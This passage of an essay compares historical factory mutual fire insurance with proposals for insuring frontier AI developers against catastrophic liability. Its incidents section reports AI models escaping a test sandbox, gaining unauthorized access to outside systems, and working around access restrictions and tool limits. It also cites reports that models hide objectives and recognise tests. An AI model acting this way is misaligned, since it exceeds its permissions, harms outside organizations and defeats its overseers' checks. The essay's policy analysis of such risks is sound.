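Many of the mutuals' precautions did protect workers. The Granite fire started with a hot bearing, a danger that the companies' later research on oil reduced. An automatic sprinkler with a good water supply might have put the fire out before smoke reached the attic. When the mutuals had owners replace steep roofs with flat ones, they also got rid of some attic workrooms like the one where Jones was trapped.

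A fire can kill many people and do little damage to a building. In 1903 fire broke out on the stage of the Iroquois Theater in Chicago, a new fireproof building with an audience of about 1,830. About 580 people died, mostly of suffocation, although little burned except scenery, decorations and upholstery. John Freeman, who had reorganized the mutuals' inspections, investigated the disaster at the request of a manufacturer who had lost two nieces. In *On the Safeguarding of Life in Theaters* (1906), he wrote that the insurers' loss was small for a theater fire. He warned that insurance rates were an incomplete guide to safety, because who lives or dies in a fire is usually decided within five minutes, while the amount of damage may stay uncertain for an hour or more.

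Freeman's main remedy was a vent above the stage, one-eighth to one-tenth of the stage's area, that would open automatically and let the smoke out. He thought it would do more for the public than everything else in the most elaborate building law, but fewer than one theatre in ten had one. Insurers had much less reason to want a vent, since the scenery could still burn.

Atkinson also stressed the first five minutes, but as the time to put a fire out, which could conflict with getting people out. At the Granite Mill, the man who tried the hose and then the water used up time in which the workers upstairs could have walked down. The table gives a rough judgement of how far different precautions served each purpose.

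| Precaution | Effect on damage | Effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Safer oil and lanterns | Fewer fires | Fewer fires to escape |
| Automatic sprinklers | Large reduction | Large reduction if the water is on |
| Thick plank floors | Slow the fire | More time to leave, unless smoke fills the stairs |
| Smoke vents above a stage | Probably little | Large reduction |
| More staircases and unlocked doors | Almost none | Large reduction |

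### The Triangle fire

On 25 March 1911 a fire at the Triangle Waist Company, a New York clothing factory, killed 146 people (145 according to the New York State Factory Investigating Commission's *Preliminary Report*). The factory occupied the eighth, ninth and tenth floors of a fireproof building, which survived. Four days later the New York newspaper The Call complained in *Fireproof Buildings* (1911) that such buildings protected property instead of workers' lives.

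The journalist Arthur McFarlane put much of the blame on insurance. In a 1913 article for Collier's, which Hellraisers Journal reprints in part, he described oil-soaked floors, bins of rags under the cutting tables, and a single fire escape. The city's fire commissioner estimated that the workers would have needed three hours to get out that way. McFarlane argued that an owner who could insure $50,000 of property for $100,000 would naturally be careless, and that insurers felt "no obligation to inspect, remove dangers" or do anything except charge a rate that matched the risk.

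The Triangle's owners, Max Blanck and Isaac Harris, had about $200,000 of insurance, some $80,000 more than the contents were worth. This estimate comes from David Von Drehle's 2003 book on the fire, as quoted on the blog owlectomy. Von Drehle also reports that when the owners applied for more cover in 1909, the insurers insisted on an inspection, and the inspector noticed that the doors on one side were "usually kept locked". McFarlane was not quite right, then, that insurers did not inspect, but this inspection did not get the doors unlocked. Harris admitted that the company sent workers out by the other exit to prevent theft, which he estimated cost about $12 to $15 a year. According to Cohen, the owners collected roughly $58,000 in insurance after the fire, or about $400 for each victim.

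Insurance brokers, whom the factory mutuals did not employ, had a reason to leave factories dangerous. Firehouse's *Triangle* explains that their commission depended on the price of the policy, and that they used their political connections to influence New York City's codes. Suppose a broker earns 10 per cent of the premium on a $100,000 policy. At a rate of 3 per cent he gets $300 a year, but if sprinklers bring the rate down to half a per cent, he gets $50. A survey of hundreds of New York factories found only one with sprinklers in 1911.

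Several years before the Triangle fire, the president of a large insurance company had explained the stock insurers' position to Freeman. He said that as an individual he would gladly see theatres made safe, but that as an underwriter, "I charge for the hazard as I find it", and theatres were profitable to insure at current rates. This reasoning made sense for a company that could charge enough to cover its claims, because those claims did not cover harm to the audience. *After Triangle Fire, Insurers Played a Leading Role in Boosting U.S. Workplace*, a much later press release from the insurance side on PR Newswire, concedes much of McFarlane's criticism. It describes insurers before 1911 as too often concerned with selling more and larger policies, and notes that neither they nor the government insisted on sprinklers.

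Many insurance men and firemen came to believe that sprinklers could have prevented the deaths, according to a report quoted in US Deadly Events' *1913 — July 22, Fire, Binghamton Clothing Company, Binghamton, NY*. New York's fire chief, Edward Croker, also blamed the locked doors and the shortage of stairs and fire escapes, according to History News Network. The Online Books Page lists a 1914 open letter from the insurance writer Edward Phelps to the state's Industrial Board on sprinklers for factory workers.

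Sprinklers would probably have saved many of the Triangle workers. In Woodbury's fire test of 1886, Grinnell's sprinkler heads opened in about a minute. But if the fire began in a rag bin under a cutting table, the tabletop would have blocked some of the water, and workers might still have needed to escape through the locked door. A mutual's inspectors would also have objected to the rags, the oil and the smoking, though they would have had less reason to object to the locks. The factory could not have joined a mutual anyway, because the mutuals stayed out of crowded city districts.

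### What became of refused mills

Atkinson does not record what happened to the mills whose policies he cancelled in 1878 and 1879. Their owners could insure elsewhere, go without insurance, or make improvements and apply again. Paper-mill owners did make improvements, but the mutuals had kept them as members at higher rates while they rebuilt, so their case is better evidence for the effect of placing conditions on insurance than for the effect of refusing it.

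In the earlier example of 100 mills, a mutual that dropped the 20 dangerous ones cut its average loss by 12 cents per $100 insured, although no mill became safer. Suppose five of the dropped owners then improve their mills to the standard of the rest and return. Across all 100 mills, including the 15 still outside, the average loss falls by only 3 cents, from 32 to 29. The rest of the fall in the mutual's own average comes from moving dangerous mills to other insurers or leaving their owners to bear the risk.

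Refusal puts more pressure on an owner when he can't easily buy insurance elsewhere. The Triangle's owners could still buy more cover than they needed, though at very high rates. According to McFarlane, some New York feather factories eventually could not buy insurance at any commission, but only after a series of suspicious fires. Atkinson reported that before Boston's stock insurers improved their inspections, his companies' inspectors regularly found rubbish in basements, bad lanterns and swinging gas jets at large properties that the mutuals did not insure. Once stock insurers also began to refuse careless owners, some of those owners must have made improvements, because they had fewer insurers to turn to.

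Switching insurers did not make a refused mill any safer for its workers. If the new insurer did not inspect the mill, the workers were worse off than before.

### Protection by law

Endicott suggested in the Jones case that the construction of factories might be a proper subject for legislation, and noted that Massachusetts had passed such an act in 1877, after the fire. According to Michigan Tech's history of the Granite Mill, the disaster led to rules requiring later mills to have fire escapes and more than one exit. By the early 1890s, fourteen North American states and provinces had factory laws and inspectors to enforce them. These laws could protect workers whether or not the factory's owner belonged to a mutual.

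After the Triangle fire, New York set up the New York State Factory Investigating Commission. The commission found that authorities were making far more inspections than before, but it expected this to last only as long as public alarm did, and it wanted clear and comprehensive legislation instead. The laws passed in 1912 covered automatic sprinklers, fire drills, rubbish removal, fireproof waste containers and the protection of gas jets (New York State Factory Investigating Commission, 1915). The mutuals had long dealt with several of these dangers to protect property, but the main purpose of fire drills was to get people out.

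Neither drills nor fire escapes were enough if a fire spread too quickly. In July 1913 a fire at a clothing factory in Binghamton, New York, killed 35 people, and a report quoted by US Deadly Events cites it as a case where a fire drill failed. The report recommends combining drills with fire-resistant construction and equipment to detect and put out fires.

A law also needed enforcement. Chicago had required sprinklers above theatre stages before the Iroquois fire, but Freeman found that no theatre had installed them. The aldermen then dropped the requirement, because managers believed sprinklers would do no good and might start a panic. In New York, a court fined Blanck $20 in 1913 for locking a door at another factory. A factory mutual could threaten a member with a much stronger penalty, the loss of insurance on his whole mill.

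Workers' compensation laws changed what an accident cost the employer instead of prescribing equipment. The employer or his insurer pays a set amount for an injury or death at work, and the worker or family need not prove the employer was at fault. In December 1910 the Maine Bureau of Industrial and Labor Statistics (1910) wrote that industrial accidents and compensation were receiving more public attention than any other question. States began to pass lasting compensation laws in 1911.

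If the owner in the staircase example had to pay compensation for deaths, he would have a financial reason to build the staircase. At $5,000 for each death, it would save him an average of $400 a year and pay for itself in five years. At $1,000, it would take 25 years. If he insured against these payments at a fixed premium, he would lose that incentive unless the insurer charged less for safe exits or required them. A fire insurer still would not have reduced its own claims by doing either, and employers' liability insurance was a separate business, with its own chapter in Zartman's collection.

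## Whether AI developers resemble the mill owners

The most important difference between the mill owners and frontier AI developers is that the mill owners insured their own property, while most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people outside the company that built the system. Mill fires also harmed others, since the deaths fell on workers. There are also far fewer AI developers than there were mill owners, several developers could suffer losses at once, and the richest can pay all but the largest claims themselves. The two groups are more alike in that both have small incidents to learn from and some cheap precautions they can take.

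| Condition | Mill owners | Frontier AI developers | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members bear the loss | Yes, for property | Only through lawsuits, contracts and reputation | Poor |
| Many members | 110 in the Boston company by 1851 | About ten | Poor |
| Independent losses | Mostly | Doubtful | Poor |
| Frequent small losses | About 1,800 small fires in fifty years at one company | Small incidents, few of which lead to claims | Partial |
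| Understood causes | Many by 1900 | Some operating mistakes, but much less of models' own behaviour | Poor |
| Tests that predict performance | Fairly good for equipment | Better at finding faults than at ruling them out | Poor |
| Cheap remedies | Sprinklers at about 1 per cent of property value | Some, but delaying a model is expensive | Partial |
| Trade secrets that inspectors can protect | Yes | Probably, with more difficulty | Partial |
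| Refusal of cover hurts | Usually | For ordinary cover, but hardly for catastrophes | Partial |
| Members cannot easily self-insure | True of most | Untrue of the richest | Poor |

### Who bears the loss

When someone uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer the damage. The developer loses money only through lawsuits, contracts and a worse reputation.

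Those costs can be large. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims, and its insurance did not cover the whole amount (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its prospectus for a planned share sale also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit.

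Victims of less familiar accidents might find it harder to make a developer pay. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, describes a common view among legal scholars that AI decisions are usually too opaque for victims to prove negligence. On the mainstream theory, this opacity justifies strict liability, under which a developer pays even if nobody can prove it was careless. Geistfeld thinks this reasoning is biased because it ignores some effects of expanding liability.

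Lawmakers have been reluctant to make developers liable. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made them liable for some harms. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the state's later law, SB 53, requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards, but limits financial penalties and does not focus on liability. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

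Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and courts would make it pay $20 billion. Trout estimates that this is about the most any company can insure commercially. The average harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer's average cost is only $200 million. The developer therefore has a financial reason to spend up to $200 million a year on prevention, and a mutual that only wanted to reduce claims would have no reason to ask for more.

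A disaster could also damage the whole industry's reputation, so developers have some interest in one another's safety. But a developer that cut corners would bear only part of this damage, just as an owner in the pool of 100 mills got back only $15 of the $1,500 he saved the others. Trout accepts that no commercial insurer could cover human extinction, but expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to reduce that risk too if the two risks are related.

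### Few members, and losses that may come together

Trout's account of the industry's finances covers eleven companies, several of them much smaller than the leaders. A pool this small has the advantage that a careful developer would keep more of what it saved the pool (a tenth with ten members, compared with a hundredth with a hundred), and the others would soon notice a careless one.

But ten members can't spread losses well. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance a year of owing $20 billion, independently of the others. Claims average $2 billion a year, or $200 million per member. About nine years out of ten have no claim. When a claim does come, it costs each member $2 billion. Atkinson wanted yearly premium income of three to four times the maximum line, so here each member would have to deposit $6 billion to $8 billion a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's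 revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion.

Now suppose one cause makes all ten liable at once. Claims still average $2 billion a year, but they come as a single $200 billion bill about once a century. Each member then pays $20 billion, the same amount it would have owed without the mutual.

It is hard to say how closely developers' losses would be linked. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) warns that most businesses rely on a few companies' models, so a fault in one model could affect many of an insurer's customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon similarly said in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that insurers could not afford a developer's mistake that became "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

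This problem is worse for an insurer of businesses that use AI than for a mutual of developers. A fault in one developer's model might harm thousands of customers, but in a mutual that would be one member's loss. The greater risk to a mutual would come from causes of loss that its members share, such as similar training methods, a common supplier, or a court ruling that applies to them all.

### Incidents in place of small fires

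In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. The models then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic responded by searching its own records and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It published the cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and urged other developers to conduct similar reviews.

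Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported a fourth case in September. The company's first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, but had missed some tests with internet access. Staff came across the missed tests while preparing transcripts for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review more closely, and Claude found no other case as serious.

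All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the real internet. If several developers used the same supplier, a mistake like this could cause linked losses.

Less serious incidents followed in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts them into four kinds:

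- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal effects outside the company, and it notified the government agencies whose websites were involved.

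Incidents like these resemble small fires, because a developer can study what went wrong before anyone suffers a large loss. But they are harder to find than fires. People usually notice a fire in a mill, whereas Anthropic did not discover one of the four serious incidents until August, seven months after it happened. The Boston Manufacturers Mutual also heard about fires because owners claimed for the damage. An AI incident that does little damage produces no claim, so an insurer would learn of it only if the developer looked for it and reported it.

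The risk of lawsuits discourages detailed incident reports. Schwarcz and Wolff note that cyber insurers may avoid collecting details of an incident because people suing the policyholder could obtain and use them. Mill owners seldom had this worry because they were claiming for damage to their own property. The public record of AI harms therefore depends largely on voluntary reports, which probably cover a small and unrepresentative share of incidents.

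OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, so developers can learn from one another without a mutual. But this falls well short of the factory mutuals' shared record of fires, because each company decided what to publish. Anthropic withheld the names of affected organizations and some details from its October account, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in those organizations' systems.

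Even a complete record of small incidents might not show how the largest losses will begin. The Boston company had no considerable loss from a fire that began in a weaving department until the explosion that cost it $225,000.

### Causes and tests

The configuration mistake was a cause Atkinson's inspectors would have understood. Like a closed sprinkler valve, it was a simple fault that someone could check for before each test. It is harder to explain why a model works around a restriction instead of stopping. When the mutuals suspected that lubricating oil was evaporating, they could heat a sample and weigh what remained. Developers have no equally dependable way to measure what a model will tend to do.

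Anthropic expects this to remain difficult. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company warned investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives or behaviour. It added that its ability to measure alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its developers intend, "may decline as a result".

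The causes of loss also change faster in AI than they did in mills. The incident in January 2026 involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By October Anthropic had released Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, all of which Mowshowitz mentions. Loss records from one model may therefore be of little use in predicting losses from the next.

People who misuse AI can also change their methods when a developer blocks one. Schwarcz and Wolff describe how cyber insurers failed to foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, when criminals locked companies' data and demanded payment. AI accidents without an attacker might be easier to predict, but Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can predict them well while the technology is changing so quickly.

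A further weakness of tests is that models often recognise when they are in one, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). Good behaviour in a test may then be a poor guide to behaviour in ordinary use. Atkinson's inspectors had a similar problem with the cheap hose that owners hung up to satisfy them, but they could test it by filling it with water under pressure. Any equivalent trial of a model is another test that the model might recognise.

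A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. If a model behaves badly even when it may have recognised the test, it probably has a real fault. OpenAI acted on failed tests when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). An insurer could therefore refuse cover with some confidence when a model fails, but would have less reason to trust a model that passed.

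Developers also disagree about how to measure a model's capabilities, which affect how much harm it could do. OpenAI's leaders suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set limits on AI. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

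The mutuals' early tests were imperfect too. In Woodbury's steam test, some sprinkler heads looked equally fast but later performed very differently over a fire. Woodbury could build a more realistic test because he knew what a sprinkler had to do and could safely light a fire under it. But nobody can safely stage a real AI catastrophe to test the safeguards.

### Whether an insurer could judge a developer

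Schwarcz and Wolff base their pessimism on the record of cyber insurance. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand it. Officials hoped that insurers would learn which precautions worked and reward customers for adopting them, as fire insurers had done with sprinklers. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that the insurance did little to improve security.

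Cyber insurers mostly rely on long questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly, or that it requires a second proof of identity at login even if it forgot some older accounts. Most insurers set the price by the customer's revenue and industry. Such prices may keep the insurer solvent, but a company that improves its security pays about the same as before.

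The two scholars expect AI insurance to follow this pattern, because AI systems are even harder to assess and loss data quickly go out of date. They want regulators to require audits, tests and reports of harm instead. Tech Policy Press is more favourable to cyber insurers. It credits their nervousness in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity) a standard precaution. Both accounts can be right, since insurers may spread a precaution without ensuring that every customer uses it properly.

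Trout replies that insurers can set conditions and base prices on scale even if they can't calculate each developer's risk precisely. Hartford Steam Boiler's record supports this, since the company charged a standard rate and refused to insure unsafe boilers.

If insurers price by scale, prevention depends entirely on those conditions. Suppose a developer could spend $40 million a year on precautions that would reduce its average liability by $100 million. If its premium depends only on its revenue, the precautions won't lower it, so the developer has a financial reason to adopt them only if the insurer requires them.

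Insurers could afford to inspect AI developers thoroughly. Schwarcz and Wolff expect competing insurers to avoid the expense of expert assessments, and a cyber insurer with thousands of customers could hardly examine each one closely. But examining ten AI developers at $10 million each would cost $100 million a year, or 5 per cent of the $2 billion in average claims from the earlier example. By comparison, boiler insurers spent half of their premiums on inspection.

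The expertise to insure AI developers is scarcer than the money. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that insurers might lack both the expertise and the capacity to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). An insurer would probably be better at judging a developer's operations than at judging its models. Its inspectors could check whether a test environment had internet access, whether staff kept and searched transcripts, and who could reach the company's most valuable files. Certifying that a model would behave well in an untested situation would be much harder.

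### Cheap precautions and expensive delays

Some precautions against AI incidents are as simple as fixing a fire door. For example, checking beforehand that a test environment was cut off from the internet would have taken Anthropic and its partner little effort and could have prevented all four of the serious incidents.

Delaying a model costs much more. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reported that in November Anthropic postponed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. A month earlier, the company had told investors that holding back a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position.

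Suppose a delay costs a developer of Anthropic's size 10 per cent of one quarter's revenue, or about $1.7 billion. Most of this would be lost profit, because the company would still have to pay for its staff and computers. A 1 per cent yearly chance of a $20 billion liability costs the developer an average of $200 million a year, so the delay would lose it money even if it removed that risk for a whole year. The delay would still cost far less than the $10 billion average harm to everyone in the earlier example.

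Much of the cost comes from competition. A mill could keep running while its owner installed sprinklers, but a developer that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If all developers accepted the same delay, none would lose customers to the others. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not limit the pace of its work unless the rest of the industry did too. Anthropic's delay a month later shows that it will sometimes act first, but it doesn't show how much business the company is prepared to lose.

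Trout argues that competition already encourages safety work that improves the product, such as making models less likely to invent facts. Mill owners likewise adopted better oils partly to save money. Work on rare catastrophes brings no such reward. Trout cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to be given higher priority, along with reports of companies rushing tests of dangerous capabilities. That evidence predates OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions in 2026 to hold back models, so developers may now be willing to give up more for safety than it suggests.

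### Trade secrets

A mutual's inspectors learn how its members work, and those members may compete with each other. Atkinson's oil survey kept the mills anonymous, and the 55 mills were similar enough that an owner could not easily guess which was which. In an anonymous survey of ten AI developers of very different sizes, a member could often tell which developer was which.

AI developers also have more to lose from a leak. Much of a mill's value was in buildings and machinery that a rival could not carry away. According to Trout, the assets of AI start-ups are mostly intangibles, such as algorithms and know-how, or the skills of their staff. A competitor could gain a great deal from a few pages about how a company trained its latest model.

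Outside evaluators may offer a way to inspect AI developers despite their secrecy. Anthropic was already preparing transcripts to share with METR when it found the fourth incident, and according to Mowshowitz it is willing to have evaluators embedded in the company. A mutual's inspectors could work under similar terms, examining each developer in private and telling the others only what they needed to know to avoid the same mistake. This would be harder to arrange than it was for mills.

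### Whether refusing cover would hurt

A mill owner who lost his policy and found no other insurer could lose most of his wealth in one fire. AI developers already operate with little insurance against a catastrophe, so refusing them that coverage would not change much.

According to EconoFact, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much cover for new AI risks as it might need. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that people familiar with OpenAI's policy put its cover at up to $300 million, although another person said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that Anthropic told investors its own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Anthropic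 also warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

Developers have more cover for ordinary claims. Trout lists three main kinds of policy: technology errors and omissions, for faulty products and services; commercial general liability, for injuries and property damage; and cyber insurance. Few of these policies mention AI, so insurers and customers can disagree about whether they cover it. The trade calls such unstated cover "silent", and *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, in Insurance Business, cites an estimate that it accounts for more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI risks. Trout reports that brokers generally expected such policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen by 2025. But the policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the disasters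 that worry people most.

Insurers are now reducing silent cover. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions policies by November 2026. Allen (2026) warns in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers' retreat could slow innovation and AI adoption, and proposes four policy changes to strengthen the insurance market.

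Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think such worries will prove exaggerated. They expect policies that expressly cover AI to grow as cyber insurance did, which started small and became a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Several start-ups are already competing to help insurers price AI risk, including Trout's employer, as Trout notes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. Exclusions may even increase demand for AI policies, because a business that loses its silent cover has a reason to buy a separate policy. Abraham is also sceptical about regulation by insurance, which is consistent with expecting the market to grow, because an insurer can pay claims without making anyone safer.

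Trout writes that business customers practically require developers to have general liability and cyber insurance, so a mutual that supplied these policies could make a developer lose customers by expelling it. A mutual that covered only catastrophes would have much less power unless governments or customers began to demand such cover, because an expelled member would be no worse off than developers are now.

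### Paying without a mutual

Refusal also matters less to a company that can pay for its own losses. In 2025 Trout thought a $20 billion liability could bankrupt many AI start-ups, but not Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. Among the start-ups, Trout considered Anthropic a possible exception because it might be able to raise more money. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion, more than six times the liability in Trout's example. But it needs much of this money for computing, on which it has committed to spend roughly $800 billion.

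Some developers have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). A company can also set up a captive, an insurer that it owns and that covers only that company. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) reports that AI data centres are driving rapid growth in captives for physical risks. These captives protect a company's own buildings and equipment, as the factory mutuals did, but don't compensate people harmed by its models.

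A developer that pays its own claims keeps the full benefit of preventing them, so it avoids the moral hazard of a pool. But no outside insurer inspects it, and it can pay no more than its assets are worth. If a company with $131 billion in assets owed $500 billion, it could pay victims about 26 cents for each dollar it owed. It would also have no financial reason to keep a $131 billion liability from growing to $500 billion, because it would be bankrupt either way.

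A mutual could help victims most with losses too large for the responsible developer to pay, but developers have the least reason to join one for such losses. In a pool of ten, the other nine members would have to pay $41 billion each to cover the remaining $369 billion. A mill owner accepted assessments because he would otherwise have borne the loss of his own mill. A developer would agree to pay for a rival's disaster in return for protection against losses that its bankruptcy would otherwise leave to the victims.

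## What a mutual insurer for AI developers would need

Developers have little reason to voluntarily join a mutual that would make them pay for a rival's disaster, so most proposals begin with a law requiring them to insure or share losses.

### Trout's mandate

Trout would require only the few developers at the frontier to buy liability insurance, and only against catastrophes that policymakers name in advance. Each policy would cover at least about $2 billion. The insurer could not exclude critical infrastructure failures, damage from the widespread use of AI agents, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. It would also need a high financial strength rating, and a developer could not use a captive insurer.

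Trout contrasts this with a weaker mandate, under which many businesses would have to insure against many kinds of AI harm, with coverage limits of about $100 million and no ban on exclusions. Insurers would exclude catastrophes, spread their attention over many customers and mostly wait to learn about the risk from claims. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurers they own, and these would do little to correct the developers' overconfidence or their haste to beat competitors.

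Ordinary insurers probably would not supply $2 billion of cover. Trout reports from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars at a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, but that the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. Trout therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they don't. Through such an association, regulators can force insurers to offer cover together. Trout expects the association to charge developers much more than a mutual would and probably to do less to prevent losses.

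Like Atkinson, Trout has an interest in the recommended system. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, did not fund the research. But *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes the company as developing the standards, audits and risk models that insurers need. Compulsory insurance would increase demand for these.

Either kind of insurer would almost certainly have a monopoly, so refusing cover would be a much stronger threat than it was for mills. A mill owner whom the mutuals expelled could try a stock insurer. If cover is compulsory and only one insurer sells it, a developer it refuses has to stop work. Rivals on the mutual's board might use this power to keep out a newcomer, or might not dare use it against the largest member. Developers would need a way to appeal to someone outside the industry.

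### Why the liability rule matters

A monopoly insurer might also resist higher safety standards. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for harm only if it took less care than it should have, and Trout notes that courts in practice tend to judge this by what the rest of the industry does. The insurer can then limit claims by keeping the industry's standards low.

Suppose each of five developers could spend $20 million a year on a safeguard that would prevent an average of $100 million of harm a year. If none of them uses it, a court is unlikely to call any of them negligent for lacking it, and the insurer pays for none of the harm. If one developer adopts the safeguard, courts may begin to expect it of the others, and the insurer could have to pay for harm at any that lag behind. The insurer would therefore save money by discouraging the first developer from adopting it. Under strict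 liability, the insurer would pay for all the harm. Without the safeguard, it would lose an average of $500 million a year, while the safeguard would cost its members only $100 million a year in total.

Trout expects an insurer under a negligence rule to bring careless developers up to the usual standard of care, but not necessarily to raise that standard. The insurer might still want a higher standard if claims were very high or unpredictable. A liability insurer can also reduce claims by helping customers hide evidence of carelessness, but hiding it is less useful when victims don't have to prove fault.

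The factory mutuals did not have this problem because they paid for a burned mill even if its owner had been careless, so low standards could only cost them money. To give an AI mutual the same incentive, lawmakers would have to make developers strictly liable. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), recommends strict liability along with two other rules from nuclear power. The first would make only the developer liable for a catastrophe, so that insurers would not face claims for the same event through many customers. The second would cap the developer's liability to keep premiums affordable, with the cap set well above what the developer could pay by itself.

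### Other ways to share the loss

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes making developers share catastrophic losses without requiring them to carry insurance. If one developer owed more than it could pay, the others would have to cover the rest. Each one's share would depend on its own riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

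Friedman hopes that developers would then watch one another, share safety tools and perhaps form mutuals, as many large American law firms have done despite competing for clients. The company responsible for the harm would normally have to spend all its own money before the others paid, so it would still have a reason to be careful. But Friedman would consider exceptions, such as for a company close to a major safety breakthrough, and many failing developers could claim to be in that position.

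The suggested formula measures a developer's size better than its care. A developer that doubled its safety work without changing its computing power or revenue would owe the same share. Its rivals would have no automatic right to inspect or expel it. A factory mutual's members could owe assessments for one another's fires, but their company had chosen which mills to insure and had inspected them. Friedman would impose the assessments first and rely on developers to arrange the inspections.

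*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposes dividing losses by size and frequency. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring smaller losses, and the federal government would reinsure extreme ones, taking on part of the insurers' risk. The pool would receive enough claims to learn from, as the Boston company learned from its many small fires, but its members would lose little from a catastrophe.

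Members of Trout's mutual would have a lot to lose, but the mutual might go many years without a claim to study. The Boston company insured small and large fires under the same policies, so it had both claims to learn from and a strong incentive to prevent losses. An AI mutual that covered only catastrophes would have to make members report incidents that had cost nobody much money.

*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) starts from the mutual clubs that insure shipowners. These clubs cover claims by others, so they are a closer match for AI liability than the factory mutuals. Shipowners founded the first club in 1855, the year after a British law exposed them to new claims for injuries and damaged property, which ordinary marine insurers did not want to cover. Twelve clubs now insure more than 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share any claim above $10 million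 and jointly buy reinsurance that extends cover to $3.1 billion. Beyond that, they have agreed to share losses up to about $9 billion.

Afroze proposes separate pools for finance, healthcare and human resources. Companies that supply or use AI above a certain scale would have to join. A pool could charge careful members less and suspend the cover of careless ones. It would compensate victims without making them prove fault, then recover the money from any member that had broken its rules. With many members, these pools could spread ordinary losses much better than ten developers could. But Afroze would also have the pools share large losses with one another, and a fault in one widely used model could cause losses in all three at once.

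| Proposal | Shared with the mill system | Missing or weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Trout | Members own the insurer, which inspects and sets conditions | Frequent claims to learn from |
| Friedman | Assessments for other members' losses | Inspection and expulsion, unless developers arrange them |
| Stetler | A common pool with many small losses | Members' stake in the largest losses |
| Afroze | Many members, safety conditions, suspension of cover | Losses that are independent of one another |

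Competitors who agree on prices and safety rules could also break antitrust law. Afroze proposes a statute giving the pools immunity. Friedman thinks courts would probably accept genuine safety agreements but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt.

### Paying for a $2 billion limit

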